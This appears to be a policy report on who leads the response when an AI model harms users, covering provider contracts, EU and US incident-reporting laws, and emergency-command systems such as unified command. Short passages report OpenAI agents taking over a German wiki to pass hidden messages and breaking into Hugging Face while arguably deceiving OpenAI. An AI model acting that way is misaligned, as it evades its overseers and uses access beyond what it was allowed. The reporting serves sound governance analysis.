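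Anthropic's terms are milder for the deployer. The deployer must cover claims related to its inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules, and a wrong answer to a permitted question falls less clearly under either category. But Anthropic's liability has the same 12-month cap, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes.

The cap does not protect either provider from claims by patients, who never agreed to it, and a provider also has its reputation to consider. But among the companies, the one that can change the model for everyone has the least money at stake under the contract. The deployer has more to lose and cannot change the model, so it has a strong reason to want a say in the response. The contract gives the provider little reason to grant it one.

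### What the companies may share and announce

The three companies have to compare evidence to find a fault, but the confidentiality clauses make this harder. Under OpenAI's clause 7, a company may share the other's confidential information only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it and have promised to protect it. The pharmacy chain is none of these to the software company. If OpenAI explained in confidence how its update had altered the model, the software company could not share the explanation with the chain without permission, unless a law required it. The chain might then have to decide, without knowing the cause, whether to withdraw the assistant.

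These terms do not stop a deployer from showing the chain what patients asked and what the model replied, because the deployer's inputs and outputs are its own confidential information. A bare warning that a model is giving wrong doses may not be confidential either. The provider's information is confidential only if the provider marked it so or the deployer should reasonably have understood that it was.

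A provider has a similar problem when it learns of a fault from one deployer and wants to help another. It can describe the fault in general terms, but the first deployer's conversations belong to that deployer. OpenAI reserved a right to share information about abusive content where reasonably necessary to protect third parties from harm. That right applies once OpenAI has suspended the customer's access or the agreement has ended. It covers only material that breaks OpenAI's usage restrictions, so it would not cover an innocent question that received a dangerous answer.

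Under clause 10, neither company may make "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without express written permission each time. The clause has no exception for emergencies. The software company could announce that its assistant had given wrong doses, and probably that a supplier's model was to blame, but naming OpenAI as the supplier would arguably need OpenAI's consent.

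Companies may not apply such clauses strictly. OpenAI told a consumer group that it had suspended FoloToy, which looks like a statement about their relationship. FoloToy may have agreed to the disclosure, its contract may have differed, or OpenAI may have thought the clause did not cover it. Anthropic has relaxed its rule. Earlier terms barred Anthropic and the customer from making public statements without permission about the customer's use of Anthropic's services. The current publicity clause drops that bar and mainly covers marketing, though the duty of confidentiality still applies.

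### When a cloud host is involved

A deployer that gets its model through a cloud host may have a different contract with the model provider, or none. Anthropic (2024) wrote separate terms in March 2024 for customers who use Claude through Google's Vertex AI, and in September for those who use it through Amazon Bedrock. Both were agreements directly between Anthropic and the customer. However, according to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, the platform's terms govern anyone who uses Claude through a third-party platform.

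A deployer on Bedrock or Vertex AI therefore cannot assume that Anthropic's 48-hour promise covers it. It has to find out whether Anthropic or the host would send the notice, and to which address. A deployer on Bedrock that was still waiting for Anthropic's routing fix in September 2025 would also have needed to know which company to contact about it.

### From the deployer to the enterprise customer

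Contracts between deployers and their customers are harder to find in public. One example is *Addendum Claude* (2026) from BRYTER, a German software company whose customers can choose Anthropic's Claude models to run its assistant, BEAMON AI. The addendum supplements BRYTER's agreements with the customer, and the downloadable copy's file name still marks it as a draft.

According to the addendum, BRYTER reaches Claude through Microsoft Foundry, where Microsoft handles routing, access checks and the connection point. Anthropic processes the questions and answers on infrastructure it manages in Amazon's or Google's cloud. A single question may therefore involve the customer, BRYTER, Microsoft, Anthropic and either Amazon or Google. BRYTER says Microsoft does not process the content of questions or answers, so Microsoft's staff might be able to tell that a request had failed but could not tell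 that an answer was wrong.

Claude is off until the customer turns it on, and the customer can turn it off again at any time and carry on with any other models BEAMON AI has. A pharmacy chain with such a switch could drop a faulty model within minutes without asking its supplier or losing the whole product. The chain would still need to know that the model was the problem and that the replacement gave correct doses.

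In its data protection addendum, BRYTER promises to tell the customer without delay about events that affect whether data can lawfully be sent to the United States. It also stays liable to the customer if Anthropic fails in its data protection duties, and will provide its data processing agreement with Anthropic on request. The addendum contains no promise to pass on a warning about bad answers, but such a promise would more naturally belong in BRYTER's main agreement.

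Some duties are not passed along the chain of contracts. German law requires lawyers and notaries to keep their clients' secrets, and Anthropic has not specifically committed to BRYTER to help them do so. BRYTER discloses this and leaves the customer to decide whether it may use Claude for such material. A customer that ignores the notice must cover BRYTER's resulting losses. The disclosure is fair, but the customer bears a risk that only Anthropic, two links up the chain, could remove.

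The addendum illustrates why the enterprise customer's position depends so heavily on the deployer, though one addendum cannot show what most deployers promise. Under clause 16.10 of the 2025 agreement, OpenAI and the deployer intend to give no rights to anyone else. If OpenAI failed to warn the software company, the pharmacy chain could not complain under OpenAI's contract. It would have to rely on its own contract with the software company or on the general law.

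### Where contracts do put someone in charge

Both providers' standard terms let them cut off service, but neither set assigns anyone to lead a joint response to harmful outputs. OpenAI also states that it and its customer are independent contractors, not partners or agents of each other. The terms do contain clauses that come close to putting someone in charge, but those clauses were written for other kinds of problems.

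OpenAI has the clearest power over a deployer's product when intellectual property is at issue. If it reasonably believes that an infringement claim is likely, it may replace the service or, as a last resort, end the agreement. The customer must promptly follow OpenAI's reasonable instructions, including an instruction to stop using the service. The 2025 agreement has no equivalent provision for a model that gives patients the wrong dose.

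Both providers' terms also cover who leads the defence when a lawsuit falls under an indemnity. The company that promised to pay controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers, and the other must cooperate. Under Anthropic's terms, a company can lose its protection if its late notice or poor cooperation seriously damages the defence. Lawyers could therefore gain a say in an incident before anyone has agreed who directs the engineers. OpenAI's 2023 terms specified that cooperation included preserving and sharing the relevant inputs and outputs. Its 2025 terms require only "reasonable cooperation", which leaves more to argue about.

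For personal data, the companies' contracts come closer to a chain of duties. OpenAI must impose obligations comparable to its own on any other company it uses to process the data, and remains liable for what that company does. Anthropic accepts a similar duty. Lawyers call this kind of term a flow-down clause. European data protection law requires much of this, which may explain why these terms are much more complete than the companies' terms on harmful answers. They pass down duties to protect data and report breaches, but they do not put one company in charge of the others.

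If the companies disagree, the formal dispute procedures are of little use during an incident. OpenAI's terms allow 60 days for informal talks before either side may start arbitration, and Anthropic's allow 45. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) gave a company that received notice of a dispute 15 days to propose a meeting between suitably senior executives, but the current version has dropped that step. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order. OpenAI's exceptions to arbitration mainly cover small claims and orders against misuse of its service or infringement of intellectual property, so a deployer would have a harder time getting an order to restore an old model.

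### Negotiated contracts

Large customers often negotiate their contracts, but the terms they get are mostly private. The US government version of OpenAI's agreement is a rare public example, with considerably better terms for the buyer. OpenAI may suspend access only for as long as reasonably necessary, and the government does not have to indemnify OpenAI. The usual liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by negligence, which could include harm from a wrong dose.

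The government also gained a veto over planned changes that would materially reduce the service, since these need its express consent. This protects an agency from losing a function it relies on. It might also slow the rollback of a useful but dangerous function, unless OpenAI could treat the danger as a Security Emergency and suspend that part of the service.

A separate addendum for OpenAI's secure government platform comes closest to requiring a joint response. Agencies that build applications on the platform must monitor them for abuse. If they detect a notable spike in severe abuse, they must notify OpenAI and discuss it in good faith. The duty does not cover harmful answers given to well-meaning users, and the addendum does not specify who decides what to do if the discussion fails.

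Even this buyer's published terms do not name a lead party for an incident. Most of the changes bring the agreement into line with federal purchasing law, and nothing in the text suggests that either side raised the question, so the omission does not show that OpenAI refused to name one. A hospital group or a bank may well have privately obtained terms that go further. Under the 2025 agreement, an order form takes precedence over OpenAI's standard terms, so a deployer with enough bargaining power could add an incident clause to the order form without rewriting the standard terms.

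## Which laws require a report, from whom and how fast

Reporting laws apply to companies whatever their contracts say. An AI incident in Europe may fall under the EU's AI Act. If personal data leaks, the incident also falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a bank or insurer has further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). California and New York have laws for developers of the most powerful "frontier" models. Because each law sets its own conditions for when a report is required, companies can face different deadlines for the same incident.

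| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Enterprise customer (EU "deployer") of a high-risk system | The application deployer first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Serious incident | Immediately | No: December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Application deployer (EU "provider") of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Formally yes, but it relies on postponed rules |
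| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Model providers that signed it | The EU's AI Office | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, but voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model developer | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
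| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model developer | New York State | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No: January 2027 |
| GDPR | Data controller, usually the enterprise customer | Data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Yes |
| DORA | Bank, insurer or other financial firm | Financial supervisor | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and 24 hours after learning of it | Yes |

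### High-risk systems and the postponed duties

Under the AI Act, the pharmacy chain is the "deployer" of the assistant and the software company is its "provider". The company that trained the model is also a "provider", but of a general-purpose AI model, which the Act covers in separate articles.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do.

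A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. A company may send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

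Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, but the provider must inform the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. On its face, this restriction doesn't cover a rollback to protect patients. But engineers often investigate and roll back at once, since restoring the old version is a quick way to find out whether the new one was at fault.

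Under Article 26, an enterprise customer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the customer takes on the Article 73 duty. The customer must also stop using the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

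*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 26. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, so Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, began to apply on August 2, 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in the deferred Section 1, and it is hard to see how a company could owe an Article 73 report about a high-risk system before those rules apply. Even once they apply, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date. Whether a new version of the underlying model counts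 as such a change will matter a great deal to application deployers.

Official guidance might have settled some of this. The European Commission (2025) noted in its September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

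### How a company can become the "provider"

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one that then remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

If the pharmacy chain sold the assistant to patients under its own brand and the assistant were high-risk, the chain would become its provider and owe the Article 73 reports, even though the software company still held the logs and ran the application. The two companies can allocate the duties differently by contract after a rebranding. The chain's staff might also take an assistant sold only to answer questions about opening hours and rewrite its instructions so that it advised on doses. If that change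 made the assistant high-risk, the chain would again be the provider.

The AI Omnibus strengthened the new provider's position. The original provider must cooperate closely, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the software company's documentation could leave the other companies to investigate without its help.

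The provider of a high-risk system, whoever that is, must also have a written agreement with the supplier of any AI model in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Open-source suppliers are exempt, except for developers of open-weight general-purpose models. The Omnibus added fines for breaking either duty, but Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so a software company cannot yet use it to press a reluctant model provider.

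### What model providers must report

The model provider's main duty comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay". The duty began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

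The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

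Signatories must also give downstream developers and users a clear channel for reporting incidents. This partly fills a gap in the providers' standard contracts, which do not require a deployer to report dangerous answers. The channel matters because a provider that nobody has told about an injury has no deadline for reporting it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the fifteen days run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

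Under the Code, companies should track near misses but need not report them. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found the term "near miss" in three of the Code's measures, on identifying risks and reassessing safety documents, and nowhere in the AI Act. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

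OpenAI reported one such case in 2026. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that outside researchers found the activity and that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report, but did not disclose when OpenAI sent it or under which provision. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition of a serious incident. OpenAI may have reported it because it had just promised to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

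A report can also lead to further questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

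New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual fifteen days. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* contrasts it with Europe's slower deadlines. Neither state's law imposes a duty on a company that builds an application on someone else's model, or on that company's customers.

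These definitions may not cover even the best-known AI incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definitions to the break-in. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, but Arnold and Llerena doubted that the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk as the law defines it. They also objected that a company may have to investigate to find out whether a model was deceptive, when the report is meant to give officials the facts for such an investigation.

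EU law may apply more broadly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the same break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. TNW gave one reason for doubt. Article 55 applies once a provider has put a model on the market, but OpenAI had never released the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in.

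### Data breaches and financial firms

The GDPR divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it for them. In the pharmacy case, the chain would normally be the controller, the software company its processor, and the model provider a further processor. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the data protection authority, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. These duties apply in addition to the breach notices the companies promise each other by contract.

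DORA has applied since January 2025 and has the shortest deadlines in the table. After its initial notification, a financial firm has 72 hours to send a fuller report, and a final report follows about a month later. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the thresholds that help a firm decide whether an incident is major, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. A firm can check most of these from its own records within hours, which is much harder with a criterion like "serious harm to a person's health".

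DORA also requires a financial firm's contracts with technology suppliers to oblige the supplier to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand. But the law concerns incidents that compromise the security of a firm's systems, so a bank might have nothing to report if its AI assistant misstated the terms of a loan while everything else ran normally.

### Which duties the pharmacy case would trigger

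Suppose the pharmacy chain operates in the EU, the model is one with systemic risk, and a wrong dose puts a patient in hospital in December 2026. The chain has no Article 26 duty yet, and the software company almost certainly owes no Article 73 report. An assistant that advises on doses may well count as a medical device, in which case the AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply to it until August 2028 at the earliest. But EU medical device law has its own incident reporting rules, which the software company would need to check on the first day. If the assistant is not a medical device, it may not be high-risk at all, since answering patients' messages about medicines does not obviously fit any purpose in Annex III.

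The GDPR's breach rules, like the contractual breach notices, would not cover the wrong dose itself. If the same faulty update led the assistant to show one patient another's prescriptions, the chain would have 72 hours to notify the authority and would probably have to tell the patients too. DORA does not cover pharmacies. SB 53 would not require a report either, even if many patients were hurt, because it limits catastrophic risks to those that involve such things as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

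The model provider would probably have to report under Article 55 if its update contributed to the injury, so the only report due under the AI Act would come from the company furthest from the patient. Suppose the chain hears about the patient on December 1 and tells the software company on December 3, and the software company needs until December 10 to trace the fault and warn the provider. Under the Code, the provider could report as late as December 25, more than three weeks after the chain found out. The requirement to report "without undue delay" may oblige the provider to report sooner, but not before it learns of the incident.

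If the chain's staff caught every wrong dose before a patient took it, these laws probably wouldn't require anyone to report it, even though the same update might be misleading another deployer's patients.

### Why the triggers miss incidents

Two papers from a 2026 workshop on AI governance help explain why the rules don't cover such cases. Gomez and colleagues devised eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten incidents, including cyber-espionage and an alleged plot to make the poison ricin. They found that five incidents qualified for escalation and two for an alert, and they discarded the other three.

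The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude Code. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. For example, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. A single image might score only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, so the case qualified only because one of the criteria groups incidents that share a cause. When Gomez and colleagues used numerical descriptions of severity, even the grouped incidents did not reach the framework's threshold of level 4 in any one category of harm. The classification therefore rested partly on judgement.

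The test is small, and Gomez and colleagues chose both the incidents and the criteria. Their criticism of the AI Act and SB 53 comes from comparing the legal texts with the problems they met in the test, not from applying the laws clause by clause to the ten cases. Most of it is easy to check against the texts. Both laws generally require a report only after harm has happened, and both treat each incident separately. DORA requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. Under a similar rule for AI, a model update that caused mild overdoses at forty pharmacies could count as one serious event.

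Gomez and colleagues argue that better triggers alone would not be enough, because a trigger depends on agreed definitions and on data that somebody holds. That data is often split between companies. In the pharmacy case, the provider knows about the update and the chain knows about the patient, so neither can tell on its own that a reportable incident has occurred.

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed definitions and monitoring practices and reached a similar view. For example, the AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, while the AI Act's definition does not. They found no agreement on whether a fault that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A deployer that relies on its dashboards to decide when a legal reporting deadline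 begins may therefore start counting late.

### A duty to report is not a right to lead

None of these laws appoints a company to lead a joint response. Articles 26 and 73 come closest in the AI Act, because together they require the customer to inform the application deployer first, and the deployer to investigate and correct the system. But they don't give the deployer power to make the model provider restore an old version or the pharmacy chain phone its patients.

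The GDPR goes further where personal data is involved. A processor may handle that data only on the controller's instructions and must help the controller deal with a breach. On paper, the pharmacy chain could therefore direct how both suppliers handle its patients' data, but it could not use that authority to choose which model version they run.

The Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk, but only within the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A deployer could ask its provider who holds these roles, since those people may be able to approve a rollback.

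A regulator can order a dangerous product off the market, but supervision is also divided. The AI Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose model and application come from the same company or group. When separate companies make them, as in the pharmacy case, the AI Office normally supervises the model and a national authority supervises the application. If patient data also leaked, the pharmacy chain would send a third report to a data protection authority.

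## How unified command works in emergency management

Firefighters, police and coastguards often have to work together without being able to give each other orders. For example, when a wildfire burns from a national forest into a city, the US Forest Service is responsible on one side of the boundary and the city's fire chief on the other. The standard American procedure for such cases is unified command, in which the responsible organisations jointly set one list of aims and run one operation, while each keeps its legal authority. Unified command is part of the Incident Command System (ICS), which most US emergency services use.

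### The Incident Command System

ICS grew out of the large fires that struck Southern California in 1970. According to Chang's 2015 doctoral dissertation, *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, crews from different agencies had no shared vocabulary, nobody could rank tasks and equipment across the whole response, and radio links, maps and weather forecasts were poor. FIRESCOPE, a federally funded programme, developed ICS to deal with these problems, and fire services later adapted it to other emergencies.

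A 2003 presidential directive required states and local governments to adopt the system to receive federal preparedness money. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the first national manual in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017, according to FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*. Because agencies had to adopt ICS to get the money, its wide use is weak evidence that it works.

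Under ICS, each person has one supervisor. An engineer lent by the model provider to the pharmacy response would take instructions from one person there, even if that person worked for another company. Each supervisor has a manageable number of subordinates, traditionally between three and seven. As the response grows, the commander appoints section chiefs for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. In a small incident, the commander may do all of these jobs.

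Responders also use the same terms. Terwilliger's *Unified Command at Wildfires* gives an example from a career in California firefighting. In ICS, a "tanker" is an aircraft that drops water or retardant, and a truck that carries water is a "water tender". A fire chief who asks for a tanker and expects a truck may get an aircraft, which costs much more. The two meanings of "deployer" could cause similar confusion in an AI incident.

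Finally, the commander moves quickly from spoken instructions to a written incident action plan, which sets out the aims for a fixed period and who will do what. On most large wildfires the period is 12 hours. Commanders and section chiefs meet at about 10 a.m. to plan the shift that starts at 6 p.m., and again at about 8 p.m. to plan the next morning's shift. Crews get the plan at a briefing before their shift.

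### Single command and unified command

In single command, the simplest arrangement, one incident commander directs the whole response. *Command and Management Under NIMS*, a lesson on the National Incident Management System, gives the example of a broken water main. Other agencies may help, but the job is mainly the public works department's, so that department provides the commander.

Even a single commander has only delegated authority. Federal wildfire standards from the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) make one person responsible for all activity on a fire. That person answers to the administrator of the agency that manages the land, who delegates authority to them. In the delegation, the administrator specifies what they want done and who may do it.

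Responders set up a unified command when no single organisation has the authority or resources to manage an incident alone. According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, the members manage the incident through aims they have all approved, without a single "Commander". Terwilliger points out that a neighbouring fire chief who comes to help does not create a unified command, because that chief has no responsibility for the burning land.

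Below the commanders, there is still one plan, one operations section and one supervisor for each firefighter. The organisations share authority over the aims, and a single line of supervisors carries them out. Three companies on a conference call may agree on aims just as well, but each then directs its own staff.

### Forming a unified command

Under *Unified Command* (2007), a chapter of FIRESCOPE's field guide, organisations with statutory responsibility for some part of the incident share command. An agency that only contributes people or equipment appoints a representative, who deals with the commanders through a liaison officer.

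This limit on seats can keep a unified command from becoming a crowd. In 1991 a railway car spilled chemicals into the Sacramento River in California. Terwilliger was on the team that gathered everyone concerned in one room and asked who thought they should be in charge. More than 60 people raised their hands. The team then asked which of them had actual responsibility for the incident and ended up with five seats, which went to the county sheriff, the state fish and game department, the state water quality agency, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the team's own commander. Many of the others later worked on the spill as technical specialists.

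The commanders meet on their own before the first planning meeting. Each states their organisation's priorities and then its legal and practical limits, so that the plan does not depend on something the organisation cannot do. They then agree on a single list of aims, an order of priority and an overall strategy. The meeting should be short, and someone should write down the important points.

In the pharmacy case, the chain might want to reach every affected patient by evening. The software company might be unable to show the chain other customers' records, and the provider might need two hours to restore the old model. Once all three know this, they could agree to switch the assistant off immediately, use the chain's own records to start calling patients, and switch the assistant back on only after testing the old model.

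Next, the commanders choose one operations section chief to direct the work. FIRESCOPE recommends the "most qualified and acceptable" person, normally but not necessarily from the organisation most involved in the incident. Acceptability matters because the chief will direct other organisations' staff, so even a highly skilled engineer would be a poor choice if the other two companies distrusted them.

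The commanders also settle how to order people and equipment and how to share the cost. Terwilliger describes two ways to divide the bill for a wildfire. The agencies can draw the work areas along their boundaries, so that each pays for what crews and aircraft do on its own land, or they can pay in proportion to the area burned. The second is simpler, but an agency may pay for work on someone else's land.

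One member speaks for the group. This member typically comes from the organisation that has committed the most resources or is most visible at the scene, though the group may instead pick its most experienced member.

### Keeping authority and committing it

According to FEMA, a unified command can allocate resources regardless of who owns them. No member gives up its authority, because each organisation commits its own people and equipment through its commander. For example, once a city's commander has approved a plan that uses the city's fire engines, the operations chief can send them where the plan requires.

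Unified command depends on each organisation sending someone who can commit it. FIRESCOPE requires members to have authority to order more resources, lend resources to others and agree to share costs. In an AI incident, an account manager who has to ask head office before approving a rollback could not do a commander's job.

When a wildfire crosses into a city, the city can delegate authority to the Forest Service's commander to fight it there, and the city's own chief joins the unified command to help set the aims. Terwilliger warns that a chief who stays outside has in effect handed the decisions to the other agency. In 2002, Terwilliger was commanding a fire that had spread into a local district. A representative of the district objected to the plans for protecting homes, but only after the morning planning meeting, when the plans were already settled. Terwilliger accepts part of the blame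 for not inviting the district's chief earlier.

### When the commanders disagree

The FIRESCOPE chapter provides no vote or other way to break a tie. It relies on prior training, on each agency knowing what the others can and cannot do, and on "an attitude of cooperation". In practice, US responders normally defer to the member with primary jurisdiction over the disputed question. At a serious road accident, for instance, the police would decide when to reopen the road, and the fire chief would decide how to free people trapped in the cars.

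Deference works less well when one question falls within two members' responsibilities. If moving the traffic would delay the rescue, both the police and the fire chief have a claim to decide. They can refer the matter to the officials who delegated authority to them, but that takes time. In a city, both departments answer to the same city manager, who can settle it. A federal agency and a city have no common superior, so only a court or a new law could impose a decision on both. The same is true of three private companies.

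A member can also leave and run its own operation. Terwilliger considers this dangerous and wasteful, because crews may get in each other's way and do the same work twice, but the procedure does not prevent it.

### The company responsible for an oil spill

The closest comparison to an AI incident is an oil spill, because a private company usually owns the source of the harm and employs the people who know how to shut it off. In the US this company is called the "responsible party" and can join the unified command. When a pipeline leaked more than 100,000 gallons near Refugio Beach in California in 2015, the command's members were the Coast Guard, the EPA, the state's fish and wildlife department and the pipeline's owner, Plains All American Pipeline, according to the training company OSHAcademy.

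The company has less authority in the unified command than the federal government. The U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, a section of the Clean Water Act, allows the president to "direct or monitor all Federal, State, and private actions" to remove a spill. If the spill is a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the president must direct them. An official called the Federal On-Scene Coordinator exercises this power. The government names the coordinators in advance, generally from the EPA for inland spills and the Coast Guard for coastal ones.

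The coordinator first judges how serious the spill is from its size, its character and the nature of the threat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Response to substantial threats to public health or welfare* (2011) requires the coordinator to take charge of a spill that poses or may pose a substantial threat. The coordinator can leave a lesser spill to the company as long as the company handles it properly, and check that it is using the resources promised in its response plan.

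The regulations, as FindLaw reproduces them, describe a response structure, such as a unified command, that joins the federal government, the state and the responsible party. The coordinator "maintains authority" within this structure. The members try to agree, but if they cannot, the coordinator can settle the matter with an order.

A company that fails to carry out a removal order without sufficient cause faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, or up to three times what its failure costs the federal spill fund. Officials can use the fund to start the cleanup and recover the money from the company later, so they do not have to wait for the companies to agree on who will pay.

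The law also limits the liability of others who help. A person who follows the national plan or an official's directions is generally not liable for the resulting removal costs or damages, which the responsible party pays instead. The protection does not cover the responsible party, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or claims for injury or death. The same rule would do little to protect a company that helped with the pharmacy incident, where injury is the main risk.

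Before any spill, operators of tankers and the riskier facilities must have a response plan that names a "qualified individual having full authority to implement removal actions". They must also secure people and equipment for a worst-case spill, by contract or other approved means, and describe their training and unannounced drills. In most cases, they may not handle oil without an approved plan. Following the plan is not a defence to liability for the spill.

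An AI incident has no equivalent coordinator, because no official has standing authority to direct all three companies in a joint response. The companies could copy some of the oil-spill rules by contract, including the named person with full authority, the help arranged in advance and the drills. A contract cannot create a public penalty, and it binds only the companies that sign it, so the pharmacy chain and the model provider would need to sign one together. The coordinator's independence is also hard to replace, since each company may lose money or face claims depending on what responders find.

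The comparison is also weaker when the cause is unclear. The owner or operator of the ship or facility is the first party responsible for an oil spill, so officials know whom to call before they know the cause. A wrong dose could come from the model, the software company's instructions or a mismatch between the two, and the companies may still be arguing about the cause when they need to act.

Legal power also does not guarantee a clear response. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, there was confusion over who was in charge. An official with the same power over AI companies would still need the provider's engineers to carry out a rollback, just as a coordinator needs the pipeline company's staff to close the valves.

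### Many incidents at once

A faulty model update may harm the users of dozens of applications on the same day. Each deployer then has its own incident, with its own customers and its own product to fix, but all of them need help from the same few engineers at the model provider.

US emergency managers use area command when several incidents need the same limited resources. Each incident keeps its own commander. The area command sets overall priorities, allocates resources among the incidents and checks that each commander is following the strategy. It has planning and logistics staff but no operations section, because the incident commanders direct operations at each scene. When several agencies or jurisdictions share responsibility, they can form a unified area command.

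*Command and Management Under NIMS* recommends the arrangement particularly for public health emergencies, which tend to be spread out, hard to identify at first and slow to develop. A bad model update has the same features.

For very large oil spills in coastal waters, the head of the Coast Guard may appoint a National Incident Commander. This person relieves the coordinator of communicating with the public and coordinating resources at the national level.

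In an AI incident, an area command would need a fair way to decide whose problem the provider's engineers fix first. A provider deciding alone might start with its largest customer, even if a small medical application was doing more harm.

### JESIP, a looser arrangement

British emergency services work together under the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles, or JESIP, which came out of a national programme begun in 2012. Police, fire and ambulance commanders each direct their own staff, with no single operations chief over all of them. Under the five principles, commanders should meet in one place as soon as practicable, speak plainly, agree priorities and a lead organisation for coordination, reach a joint understanding of the risks, and keep a shared picture of what is happening.

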